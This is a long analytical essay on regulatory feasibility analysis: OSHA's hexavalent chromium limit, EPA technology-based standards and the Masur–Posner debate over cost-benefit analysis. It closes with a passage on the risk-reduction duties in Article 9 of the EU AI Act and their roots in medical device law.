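# Feasibility analysis in regulation, Masur and Posner's critique of it, and what both mean for AI rules

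## How regulators set a limit by what industry can bear

Feasibility analysis is a method American regulators use to decide how strict a health, safety or environmental rule should be. The regulator identifies a hazard, looks for equipment and working methods that would reduce it, and estimates whether the industry that causes it could pay for them. Then it sets the strictest limit the industry could meet and still survive. A law that calls for this contains a feasibility standard, which is a duty to reduce the hazard as far as the industry can, without weighing benefits against costs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, sets its limits on toxic substances this way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar method for much of the air and water pollution from factories.

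An agency applying a feasibility standard gives cost a good deal of weight but doesn't compare it with benefit. Driesen's *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) complained that advocates of reform often confuse considering cost with comparing cost and benefit. The agency asks what the industry can afford and judges this by lost revenue or profit, bankruptcies and plant closings, the measures Eric Posner listed in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

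The main alternative is cost-benefit analysis (CBA), in which the regulator expresses a rule's costs and benefits in money and compares them. To decide how strict the rule should be, the regulator also needs a criterion, and people often confuse two. Suppose that a rule of strictness s brings benefits B(s) at a cost C(s). The first criterion requires only that benefits exceed costs, B(s) > C(s), and many levels of strictness may meet it. The second requires the regulator to keep tightening the rule until marginal benefit equals marginal cost, B′(s) = C′(s). In the usual case, where each further step costs more and gains less, only one level meets the second criterion, the one at which net benefits, B(s) − C(s), are largest. Driesen, in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), calls these the "no excess cost" and "efficiency" criteria.

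In an invented example, a mild rule costs $10 million a year and brings $40 million in benefits, a medium rule costs $30 million and brings $65 million, and a strict rule costs $70 million and brings $75 million. All three have benefits above their costs, but the medium rule has the largest net benefits, at $35 million. Moving from the medium rule to the strict one adds $40 million in costs and only $10 million in benefits. A regulator under a feasibility standard would ignore the benefit figures at this stage and ask what the industry could afford. The regulator must choose the strict rule if the industry could survive paying $70 million, but must stop at the mild rule if the industry would collapse at any cost above $20 million.

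In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) use two rules, one from OSHA and one from EPA, to argue against the method. Most of what follows is about the OSHA rule, which covers hexavalent chromium.

### The statute and the leading cases

The best-known feasibility standard is section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Congress required the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to set standards for toxic materials using the best available evidence. Each standard must be the one that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health or functional capacity", even an employee regularly exposed to the hazard throughout a working life.

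Congress did not define "feasible", so the courts did. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), known as the cotton dust case, textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits of a dust limit justified its cost. The Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that the Act requires a feasibility analysis, not a cost-benefit analysis. On the Court's reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether industry could achieve the protection.

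A year earlier, in the lead case, *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington had worked out what OSHA must prove. Later courts have borrowed its tests, including the Third Circuit in *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA* (2009). A limit is technologically feasible if there is a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet it in most of the firm's operations. OSHA may rely on emerging equipment if firms could refine it and put it to use before the deadline, so a limit can be somewhat stricter than current practice. For economic feasibility, OSHA must estimate the costs of compliance and show that they will probably not "threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A limit can pass that test even if it means "disaster for some marginal firms".

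Before OSHA considers feasibility, it must also find a significant risk that a change in practices would reduce, as a plurality of the Supreme Court held in the 1980 benzene case. The plurality said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

### OSHA's procedure in the chromium rule

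Hexavalent chromium is a form of the metal that platers, painters and pigment makers use on purpose and that welders of stainless steel breathe in as fume. It causes lung cancer, asthma and damage to the nose. OSHA's first limit, which it adopted in 1971, was 52 micrograms per cubic meter of air (µg/m³). The number came from a recommendation of 1943 whose aim was to protect nasal tissue, long before regulators treated the substance as a carcinogen. (Some accounts give the old limit as 100; it is the same limit, by weight of chromium trioxide.)

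The agency was slow to replace it. According to Open Casebook's *The story of Hexavalent Chromium*, unions and others petitioned for a new limit in 1993, and OSHA promised a proposal by March 1995. In 1998 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, declined to order the agency to act. By 2002 the same court had lost patience and ordered OSHA to proceed. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 µg/m³ in October 2004 and published a final limit of 5 µg/m³ in February 2006.

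The preamble to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) sets out the full procedure, starting with the risk. OSHA relied mainly on two groups of chromate production workers with decades of exposure records, and fitted a model in which the relative risk of lung cancer rises linearly with cumulative exposure. The model predicted 101 to 351 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit for 45 years. That is at least a hundred times the one-in-a-thousand benchmark from the benzene case, so the risk was clearly significant.

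Next the agency sorted the affected businesses into "application groups" of firms whose workers do the same task, whatever the firms sell. A given kind of welding produces much the same fume in a shipyard as on a building site, and the same controls work on it.

OSHA (2006) then drew up an exposure profile for each group, job by job, from site visits, its own inspection database, published studies and company submissions. It used the median exposure because a few badly run workplaces would pull an average upward. Where it had no measurements for a job, it used those from a similar and usually dirtier one. For example, it applied figures for workers bagging pigment powder to workers bagging plastic colorants, which if anything overstates the controls the second group would need. Alongside each profile, the agency listed the controls already common in the group, further controls firms could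 add, and possible substitutes for the chromium. OSHA prefers engineering controls such as ventilation and enclosure, then changes in working practice, and lastly respirators, which it regards as unreliable and hazardous in themselves.

OSHA then estimated the cost of compliance for each industry and compared it with the industry's revenues and profits. OSHA generally treats a standard as economically feasible if it costs less than 1 percent of revenues, and it also checks whether the cost exceeds 10 percent of profits. Crossing either threshold prompts a closer look but does not by itself make a limit infeasible. The agency defended the two figures on the grounds that industries regularly survive changes of this size. For example, it estimated that a permanent 10 percent loss of profits is roughly equivalent to a 50 percent fall lasting one year, and said that average corporate profits had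 fallen by about that much twice between 1990 and 2002 without threatening industry's survival.

That last comparison is questionable. At the 7 percent discount rate OSHA used, losing a tenth of profits forever is equivalent to losing about 1.4 years' profit today, nearly three times the loss from one year at half profit. The two losses are equal only if the "permanent" one lasts six or seven years.

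In the chromium rule, nine industries crossed the revenue line at a limit of 5, and another 22 crossed only the profit line. Many were unusual cases, such as the single establishment in performing arts and spectator sports that had reported electroplating, and OSHA reasoned that such businesses could stop plating. Electroplating job shops, which plate other companies' parts for a fee, were a more serious case. Compliance with a limit of 5 would cost them 1.24 percent of revenues and 30 percent of profits, well past both lines. OSHA still found the limit feasible. It reasoned that the shops could probably raise their prices, because customers need the plating and it makes up little of the price of what they sell. The shops' profits had also changed by as much as 49 percent in a single year without destroying the industry.

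Finally, because the Act requires OSHA to go as far as is feasible, the agency must choose the lowest limit that passes both the technological and the economic test.

### Why OSHA stopped at 5

At the proposed limit of 1, complying would cost the plating shops 2.7 percent of revenues and 65 percent of profits. In almost all its earlier health standards, OSHA had kept the cost to the worst-hit industry under 2 percent of revenues. OSHA thought that the older and less profitable shops might be unable to pass on the cost, and that the limit could therefore alter the industry's competitive structure. That is enough to fail the test from the lead case, even though OSHA did not think the limit would wipe out the industry.

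Most of the workers who counted against the lower limit were welders, however, and there the obstacle was technical. Two common kinds of stainless steel welding could not get down to 1 µg/m³ without respirators. Welders move between tasks, sometimes within a shift, and work side by side, so OSHA concluded that it could not separate the high exposures from the low ones and declared the limit infeasible for welding as a whole. About two thirds of aerospace painting had the same trouble. For makers of chromium pigments, catalysts and dyes, the agency merely lacked clear evidence that a limit of 1 was achievable. The Third Circuit set out the count:

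| Group | Workers | OSHA's finding at a limit of 1 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Welding | 270,000 | Technologically infeasible |
| Electroplating job shops | 33,400 | Economically infeasible |
| Aerospace painting | 8,300 | Technologically infeasible |
| Pigment, catalyst and dye production | 469 | Technological feasibility not proven |
| Total | 312,169 of 558,431 (55.9%) | |

For the other 44 percent or so, OSHA accepted that a lower limit might be achievable in some industries, but it still set a single limit. Setting several would have meant proving feasibility separately for each of more than thirty sectors, and a firm that both welds and plates might have had to meet two limits in one room. OSHA made one exception, for employers who paint whole aircraft or large parts. They need only reach 25 µg/m³ with engineering and work-practice controls, and may use respirators to get from there to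 the limit. The agency did not look closely at 2, 3 or 4 µg/m³, as it had received no data or recommendations on any limit between 1 and 5, so in effect it chose "the lowest feasible level" from those two candidates.

OSHA estimated 10 to 45 lung cancers per 1,000 workers over a career at the new limit of 5 µg/m³, compared with 2.1 to 9.1 at 1 µg/m³. It called the risk remaining at the new limit "clearly significant".

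### The cost-benefit figures OSHA could not use

OSHA did conduct a CBA of six possible limits, but labeled it informational because the Act does not let the agency choose a limit on that basis. It expected the final rule to cost private employers about $288 million a year and to prevent between 1,782 and 6,546 lung cancers over the working lives of the current workforce. It valued each death avoided at $6.8 million, a figure from EPA. For each nonfatal cancer, it used a range from $188,502, which covered medical bills and lost output, to about $4 million, an estimate of what people would pay to avoid the disease.

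A rough calculation shows how much the benefit depends on the risk estimate. Spread over 45 years, the prevented cancers come to between 40 and 145 a year. If all were fatal, preventing them would be worth about $270 million to $990 million a year, before discounting for the delay between exposure and disease. The bottom of that range is already slightly below the cost, and discounting would lower the whole range.

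OSHA (2006) reported the result as a set of conditions. If the true risk lay at the bottom of its range, costs exceeded benefits whatever else it assumed. If the risk lay at the top, the answer turned on the discount rate and on the latency period, the years between exposure and cancer, for which the agency tried values from 15 to 30:

| Limit (µg/m³) | Benefits exceed costs at a 7% discount rate if latency is | Benefits exceed costs at a 3% discount rate if latency is |
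|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 20 years | any length tried |
| 10 | under 25 years | any length tried |
| 5 (final rule) | under 25 years | any length tried |
| 1 (proposal) | under 20 years | any length tried |
| 0.5 | no condition listed | 20 years or less |
| 0.25 | no condition listed | no condition listed |

These conditions determine only whether benefits exceed costs. To find the limit with the largest net benefits, a regulator has to compare each step with the one before. OSHA calculated those increments too, again for information only. It added that eliminating significant risk as far as feasible and maximizing net benefits "may result in very different regulatory outcomes".

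### The challenge in court

Both sides sued. Public Citizen's Health Research Group and the steelworkers' union wanted the limit of 1, while the Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, argued that the rule covered too many power plants. In February 2009 the Third Circuit upheld the limit of 5. It sent back to OSHA one provision, under which employers had to tell workers their exposure results only when those results exceeded the limit.

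The union side's best argument was that only 22.3 percent of stainless steel welders would have needed respirators to meet a limit of 1, so most operations could comply and the limit was feasible under its reading of the lead case. The judges answered that such a rule would excuse employers from cleaning the air any further as long as no more than 49 percent of their workers wore respirators. They also let OSHA keep its application groups because section 6(b)(5) does not require the agency to analyze workers by industry. Throughout, the court considered only whether OSHA had explained its decisions and had substantial evidence for them, not whether 5 was the best limit.

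### EPA's technology-based standards

Pollution law has its own versions of the feasibility standard, usually called technology-based standards. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA sets discharge limits for each class of factory according to what the best available technology can achieve. It considers the cost of that technology, but the Supreme Court held in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980) that it need not compare the cost with the benefits of cleaner water. An appeals court later framed the question as whether the industry can reasonably bear the expense. The Clean Air Act has similar provisions, such as the requirement that large new sources of pollution install the "best available control technology." According to Driesen, technology-based provisions are the dominant type in American environmental law, and a minority of statutes, such as those on pesticides and toxic substances,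 take a cost-benefit approach. National air quality standards follow a stricter rule, under which EPA sets them by what public health requires and may not consider cost.

EPA's procedure resembles OSHA's but largely omits the risk assessment. The agency surveys the plants in a category, identifies candidate technologies, estimates what each would achieve and cost, and then compares the cost with the companies' finances to estimate how many plants would close. Courts review this last step. In 1977 the Third Circuit sent back limits for steel mills because EPA had commissioned a study of the industry's ability to pay and then given it too little weight.

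The pulp and paper rule of 1998 is the standard example. Mills that bleach pulp with chlorine discharge dioxins, and EPA compared several ways of bleaching with less chlorine or none. It based its main water limits on replacing elemental chlorine with chlorine dioxide. EPA rejected stricter options, including an extra stage of treatment with oxygen before bleaching, partly because of the financial effects it predicted for the mills and the companies that owned them.

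### The standard's position today

Presidents have added their own requirements to those in the statutes. Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, trace these to an order by President Carter that every later administration had kept in some form when they wrote. Agencies under direct presidential control must prepare a full CBA for any rule with large economic effects. But an order cannot override an Act of Congress, which is why OSHA calculates net benefits and then disclaims them.

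It is hard to predict how closely a court will review a feasibility finding. Bull and Ellig read 33 appeals court decisions on agencies' economic analysis and found that judges were consistently demanding when Congress had listed the costs and benefits to consider. When the statute only required a "feasible" rule or used a similarly loose term, some courts examined the analysis closely and others deferred almost completely.

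The appeals court in Washington applied the tests from the lead case again in 2017, when it upheld OSHA's limit on silica dust. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The bar on using CBA to choose OSHA's health limits should survive that change, because the cotton dust ruling predates *Chevron* and rests on the Court's own reading of the Act. OSHA's choice of method is more open to challenge, because the Third Circuit cited *Chevron* when it approved the application groups. A challenger who raised the same objection in 2025 or 2026 would be asking judges to decide for themselves what section 6(b)(5) requires.

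## The dispute between Masur and Posner and the defenders of feasibility

The strongest argument for feasibility concerns who bears the cost of a rule. Driesen imagines a carcinogen in a television factory. Removing it would cost $10 million and save one person from a painful death. If the industry sells a million sets a year, it can recover the money by charging $10 more per set, and Driesen would adopt the rule because no buyer is noticeably worse off. If the same $10 million would instead close much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, a feasibility standard would block the rule. Driesen thinks a reasonable person could still insist on saving the life, or could decide that an agency should not impose unemployment on that scale.

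A CBA that counts only compliance costs gives the same result in both cases. The rule costs $10 million and fails at OSHA's value of $6.8 million per life.

Driesen calls the idea behind the example the concentration principle. A burden shared by many people rarely does any of them much harm, but the same total can ruin lives if it falls on a few. Pollution usually does concentrated harm, since one person gets cancer and the neighbors do not. Firms usually spread compliance costs through their prices. When plants close, though, the burden also falls on a few people, and Driesen argued in 2005 that this is the one situation in which regulators have reason to hold back. People who lose their jobs lose colleagues, part of their identity and a sense of control over their lives, and Driesen cites research showing that they remain less happy even after finding new work. Consumption beyond the basics,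 by contrast, has only a weak link to happiness.

Driesen goes too far in saying that widely spread costs "simply deserve no weight" against such harms. Waisman (2016) points out in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* that a loss of $1 each for 100,000 people still matters to anyone who cares about total well-being. Small costs from many rules also add up for each consumer. Driesen suggests that Congress could periodically review the cumulative cost of whole programs, but an agency writing a single rule could still ignore what that rule adds to the total.

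### Fairness as a foundation

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) defends feasibility without claiming that small costs don't matter. A person who accepts a slightly riskier car for a lower price gets both the risk and the saving. CBA applies the same reasoning to society, where workers may bear the risk while customers get the lower price. Keating thinks this ignores the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another.

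Keating also puts avoiding harm ahead of providing benefits. Death, disability and disease take away abilities that people need whatever they want from life, and few benefits add anything comparable. Keating's example, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, is extraordinary hand-eye coordination, which is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor. Workers therefore have a stronger claim to safety than customers have to cheap goods. For Keating, this claim gives way only when further precautions would end a valuable activity, because ending it might hurt the people who depend on it as badly as the risk hurts the workers.

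Waisman thinks this leaves a gap. If only the loss of an industry can outweigh a significant risk, then a regulator must require every further reduction, however small, at any cost the industry can survive. Waisman closes the gap by comparing individuals' prospects. This approach comes from contractualism, the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject. Waisman judges each person's prospects before anyone knows who will fall ill.

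Suppose 100,000 workers each face a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, and each would pay $600 to eliminate it. Eliminating the risk costs $100 million, which five million customers would cover by paying $20 each. The total benefit is only $60 million, so the rule fails a cost-benefit analysis. But Waisman considers it unreasonable for a customer to refuse to pay $20 when that means asking a worker to bear a burden worth $600.

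Waisman applies the same reasoning to chromium. At a 7 percent discount rate and the middle of OSHA's benefit range, tightening the limit from 10 to 5 µg/m³ costs another $112 million a year and brings $94 million in benefits. But Waisman values the reduction in risk at $4,369 a year for each worker, while the cost is $112 a year for each consumer if a million consumers share it.

The contrast is real but smaller than that. About 40,500 workers were exposed at 10 µg/m³ or above. At $4,369 each, their benefit would total $177 million, enough for the stricter limit to pass a CBA as well. Waisman did not discount the worker's benefit for the years between exposure and cancer, but the $94 million is discounted. Dividing the $94 million among the roughly 68,300 workers exposed at 5 µg/m³ or above gives about $1,380 each. This is still twelve times the consumer's share, but the ratio depends on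 the guess that there are a million consumers. If there were about 80,000, the burdens on each worker and each consumer would be equal.

Waisman accepts that the argument does not support every feasible rule. If a million consumers had to pay $1,000 each to spare a million workers a one-in-a-million risk, the rule would be unfair to the consumers even if the industry could easily survive it. Waisman claims that such cases seldom arise with toxic substances.

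### The objection in principle

Masur and Posner argue that feasibility analysis leads to both overregulation and underregulation. An agency must require precautions that cost far more than the harm they prevent if the industry is rich enough to afford them. It must also leave a hazard in place when a poor industry can't afford the precaution, even if that precaution would save many lives cheaply. The protection people get therefore depends partly on the profits of the industry that endangers them. In a blog post about the article, Posner called the approach "conceptually confused and economically incoherent" and said it should appeal to neither side in the argument over regulation.

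Masur and Posner also argue that no moral theory supports feasibility analysis. In passages that Keating quotes, they write that it "does not reflect deontological thinking" (reasoning from duties and rights) and that nobody has constructed a theory of well-being that fits it. This part of their critique was weak even in 2010. As Waisman notes, they dismissed the rights-based option quickly and did not discuss Keating's articles, which had defended feasibility analysis on that basis since 2003.

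Driesen replies that Masur and Posner's main objection is circular. They define overregulation and underregulation as departures from the cost-benefit optimum, so a method with a different aim is bound to produce both. Driesen adds that they are unclear about their own test, because they begin by asking only that benefits exceed costs and later fault OSHA for not choosing the limit with the largest net benefits.

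The charge of circularity is fair about the two labels, but much of the objection holds without them. Suppose two industries use the same chemical, their workers face the same risk, and the same ventilation would protect them at the same cost per worker. The industry with wide profit margins must install it, while the one with thin margins is excused. Workers in the excused industry have a complaint that doesn't depend on CBA, and anyone who thinks regulators must justify a policy to each person has to answer it. Driesen answers that regulators can often make up for a lax rule in one industry with stricter rules in others. That may work when many industries put the same pollutant into one river, but stricter rules elsewhere don't protect a worker breathing fumes in a plating shop.

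A better answer, from Waisman, is that such a worker might rationally prefer a small risk of death to losing the job. This argument doesn't cover people who gain nothing from the industry, such as Waisman's example of people who catch their food downstream of a television factory and have never owned a television.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a harder case, which Waisman takes up. A rule would cost $2 billion and save 5,000 lives, or $400,000 per life, but many firms could not afford it and would fail. If the industry makes vaccines that save 10,000 lives, closing it would do more harm than good. Waisman notes that the rule's true cost is then far more than $2 billion, because it includes the loss of the vaccines. A complete CBA would count that loss too, so the two methods need not disagree. If the industry makes televisions, Waisman doubts that it deserves to continue, at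 least when its risks fall on people who gain nothing from it. Waisman therefore defends the feasibility limit only for industries that do more good than harm overall. Applying that condition requires weighing an industry's benefits against its harms, which Congress told OSHA not to do when setting limits. Barbara Fried, another legal scholar, suggested to Waisman that the government could instead subsidize the precautions.

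Driesen gives feasible regulation only qualified support, never claiming that the feasibility principle is ideal and conceding that the concentration principle cannot settle a choice between a life and thousands of jobs. Driesen argues that Congress made a reasonable choice about a hard question and can set stricter rules for particular substances.

### The practical objections

Masur and Posner drew their practical objections largely from the chromium rule and EPA's pulp and paper rule. Driesen, whose article cites their arguments page by page, accepts that agencies do feasibility analysis imperfectly. The general reply is that Masur and Posner compare feasibility analysis with an idealized cost-benefit analysis, and that real cost-benefit analyses have the same faults.

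One objection is that nobody has said how many closures count as "widespread". For the pulp and paper rule, EPA chose an option that it expected to close two of 158 mills over options that would have closed four or nine, and it had no principle for deciding where to stop. Driesen admits the vagueness but points out that many rules close no plants, in which case the agency picks the strictest option. Congress could also fix a number, such as 10 percent of plants. Masur and Posner call a fixed number arbitrary, and Driesen answers that setting a speed limit at 55 rather than 65 is just as arbitrary. That seems right, although a fixed percentage would still protect workers in profitable industries better than workers in struggling ones.

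Another objection is that an agency can change the result of a feasibility analysis by redefining the industry. The closure of ten plating shops may be a disaster for "plating" but trivial for "metal products". Driesen finds the same problem with CBA in a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court struck down EPA's ban on most asbestos products. The ban as a whole cost $2 million to $4 million per life saved, while the court put the figure for asbestos pipe alone at $43 million to $76 million. But a regulator using CBA has a reason to look at pipe separately, because it can then ban only the products for which a ban is worthwhile. A feasibility standard gives the agency no comparable reason to prefer one grouping to another, and if the agency keeps dividing the industry, it ends up with single firms, any of which might fail. The objection is therefore stronger against feasibility than against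 CBA.

Masur and Posner also complain that agencies rarely require technology that does not yet exist, because courts demand so much proof that it will work. That leaves agencies to choose between precautions already on the market and a ban. The fault lies more with the agencies and courts than with the standard, since, as Waisman notes, the leading case lets OSHA set limits that no plant has ever met. Driesen argues that CBA would make matters worse, because the agency would have to estimate what an unbuilt technology will cost, instead of just showing that it won't bankrupt anyone.

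Another problem with feasibility analysis is that its result depends on the order in which agencies make rules. An industry that has just paid for one set of controls may be unable to afford the next. Driesen replies that order matters even more in CBA, and imagines a $100 million rule to stop factories from sucking in fish with their cooling water. In a dirty river, the rule saves five million fish worth $10 each and fails the cost-benefit test. After twenty years of cleaner water, it saves 20 million and passes. But in this example the result changes because the rule achieves more, whereas under a feasibility standard a minor hazard regulated first can use up money needed to control a worse one. Driesen has a better example in EPA's rule on mercury from power plants. The equipment that captures mercury also captures soot, which kills far more people, but EPA had already issued a soot rule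 and so credited the mercury rule only with the benefits that remained.

Finally, Masur and Posner argue that plant closures are a poor measure of lost jobs. A firm can close a plant and transfer its workers, or keep it open and dismiss half of them. Driesen considers transfers too rare and unpredictable to matter much, and says that any forecast of job losses must begin with closures. In three federal surveys covering 2001 to 2007, closures caused between 43 and 49 percent of the job losses among long-term employees. These figures support Masur and Posner at least as well as Driesen, since more than half the losses had other causes. Driesen accepts that agencies should also forecast job losses at plants that stay open, and says that they usually do.

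Masur and Posner also claim that CBA lowers the cost of making decisions "through the magic of quantification". Driesen has the much stronger argument here. For a CBA, the agency must study the technology and its cost, as in a feasibility analysis, and also put a figure on the harm the technology would prevent. Driesen reports that after the asbestos decision required a CBA of every option, EPA largely gave up using its main power to restrict toxic substances.

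### What the chromium figures show

Both sides use the chromium rule as evidence. The table below combines figures, in millions of dollars a year, that Driesen and Waisman took from OSHA's analysis. The last two columns use the middle of the benefit range.

| Limit (µg/m³) | Costs | Range of benefits | Net benefits at 7% | Net benefits at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109–112 | 13–288 | −24 | 56 |
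| 10 | 165–170 | 25–584 | 6 | 165 |
| 5 | 273–282 | 36–896 | −12 | 231 |
| 1 | 552–570 | 53–1,382 | −156 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 996–1,033 | 57–1,496 | −584 | −160 |
| 0.25 | 1,762–1,815 | 60–1,587 | −1,340 | −874 |

At every limit except 0.25 µg/m³, the costs fall within the range of benefits, so OSHA could not tell whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs, let alone which limit was best. Masur and Posner put the optimum between 1 and 10 µg/m³. Driesen objects to relying on the middle of the range of benefits, because nothing shows that the middle is the most likely value. Feasibility analysis produced a single limit, 5 µg/m³.

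But Driesen makes that answer seem more clear-cut than it was. Driesen writes that OSHA expected any stricter limit to destroy at least one industry. OSHA did not predict that even for the platers at a limit of 1, and its analysis could not have led it to choose 2 or 3, because it had not examined those limits closely.

The cost-benefit figures are also more useful than Driesen allows. For mid-range benefits, the best limit is 10 at a 7 percent discount rate and 5 at 3 percent. For the highest benefits, it is 5 at 7 percent and 1 at 3 percent. For the lowest benefits, all six limits cost more than they are worth. A regulator who wanted above all to avoid a large mistake could compare how far each limit might fall short of the best choice across these cases. The worst shortfall is about $246 million a year for a limit of 5, $411 million for a limit of 10 and $517 million for a limit of 1.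 Keeping the old limit could forgo as much as $830 million. So a cautious regulator using CBA could reasonably have chosen 5 as well.

Feasibility analysis gave OSHA a more definite answer than cost-benefit analysis did, but the agency needed the cost-benefit figures to see whether that answer was sensible. The case is also poor evidence that feasibility standards go badly wrong in practice, since OSHA's limit is within the range Masur and Posner thought best.

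### Counting unemployment as a cost

If the defenders' main concern is job loss, a regulator could count it in the CBA. According to Driesen, the 2010 article already said that CBA could "easily accommodate" the hardship of losing a job, although Masur and Posner doubted that it was more than temporary. In *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), they estimated its cost in dollars. Waisman reports their estimate as well over $100,000 per lost job and perhaps as much as $260,000, including lost lifetime earnings, unhappiness and a higher risk of death.

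These figures make Driesen's television example much less persuasive. Ten thousand lost jobs would cost at least $1 billion, so a CBA would weigh against the rule that closes the factories even more strongly than a feasibility standard would. The two methods would still differ narrowly when buyers pay $10 more per set, but an agency that valued a life at more than $10 million would agree with Driesen there too.

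Waisman uses the same estimate to defend the chromium limit. If tightening it from 10 to 5 gave each worker a 10 percent chance of losing the job, the expected loss would be at most $26,000 per worker. The reduction in risk would be worth about $175,000 over forty years, or about $55,000 at the lower value of $1,380 a year. OSHA made no such forecast of job losses, and Waisman thinks the 10 percent figure is probably too high.

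Masur and Posner have continued to write about CBA. Their *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2017) examines judges' role in it. A 2025 article by the pair, included in the University of Chicago Law School's publication list *Eric Posner*, is about the political foundations that CBA shares with originalism, the view that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning.

Driesen had anticipated the proposal to count unemployment in CBA. To put a price on lost jobs, an agency must first predict how many jobs a rule will eliminate, which requires estimating which plants the rule would close. So even if Congress abolished the feasibility standard, the agency would still need a feasibility analysis as one step in its CBA.

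## Feasibility wording in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a form of the feasibility standard. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, help decide who gets credit or control a safety function in a medical device. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Frontier AI models come under Article 9 only when someone builds them into a system with a high-risk use.

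Article 9(5), as the online AI Act Explorer reproduces it, requires the provider to ensure "elimination or reduction of risks" it has identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". The residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, must also be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects some qualified applicants, and retraining it would halve the errors. The provider must retrain it even if the original error rate was tolerable, because the improvement is technically feasible. The provider then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove through design, and gives the organizations that will use the tool information and, where appropriate, training. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market, as the German engineering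 association VDE explains in *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). OSHA's standard has no such prohibition, and work with chromium continued despite the significant risk that remained.

Article 9(3) complicates this, because it limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, the acceptability test would not apply to a danger that no reasonable measure would reduce. Those are the cases where the test matters most, so a court might well prefer a narrower reading.

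### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP). *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares that proposal with the amendments from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The table shows the Commission's, Parliament's and final versions.

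| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Role for outside experts and stakeholders | None | When relevant | None |
| Weighing safeguards against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |

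The limit to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate came from the Council. So negotiators kept Parliament's feasibility phrase but dropped much of the wording that would have softened it.

"Technically feasible" corresponds to OSHA's test of technological feasibility, but Article 9 has no counterpart to OSHA's economic test. A provider cannot avoid the duty by showing that a safeguard would bankrupt it, or even all its competitors. However, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires governments to consider the "economic viability" of small and medium-sized firms, and of somewhat larger "mid-cap" ones, when they impose penalties.

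The two systems also differ in who decides what is feasible. OSHA studies whole industries, publishes its reasoning and defends one limit in court. Under the AI Act, each provider assesses its own system and, by default, certifies its own compliance.

Masur and Posner did not write about AI, but two of their objections are relevant to Article 9. The objection that protection varies with an industry's profits does not apply, at least on paper, because the duty does not depend on profits. Their objection about overregulation applies more strongly to Article 9 than to OSHA, since Article 9(5) sets no cost at which a provider may stop reducing risk.

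### The medical device experience

The Commission took AFAP from European medical device law, where it had already caused problems. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the 2009 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treated AFAP as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to the gain. At the time, manufacturers also normally did not try to reduce risks that were both unlikely and minor.

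The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition of the standard required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that the change had created uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", since a manufacturer can nearly always add another safeguard. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to use a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpret this as advice to conceal the analysis. It could also be ordinary advice to keep business records apart from safety records, but in either case companies continued to consider costs.

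Certifiers now accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible (AFAP). The EU's 2017 medical device regulation also defines AFAP as reducing risks "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Guidance on the standard gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to operate on tissue. The manufacturer doesn't have to lower its power below the effective level, because that would reduce the risk but make the device useless. The definition doesn't mention the device's price. The Commission borrowed the AFAP wording for its AI proposal but left out the definition.

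This history is good evidence that people struggle to apply a duty with no stopping point. It is weaker evidence of how the duty affected patients, because Fraser and Bello y Villarino rely on a certifiers' paper and consultants' advice, not on data about whether devices became safer, more expensive or harder to get.

### The argument for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the AI Act to use reasonableness, the test courts apply in negligence cases. Courts in common law countries consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much the precaution costs and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. Judges seldom put numbers on these factors and mostly look for obvious disproportion. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many accidents, but no country wants traffic to move that slowly.

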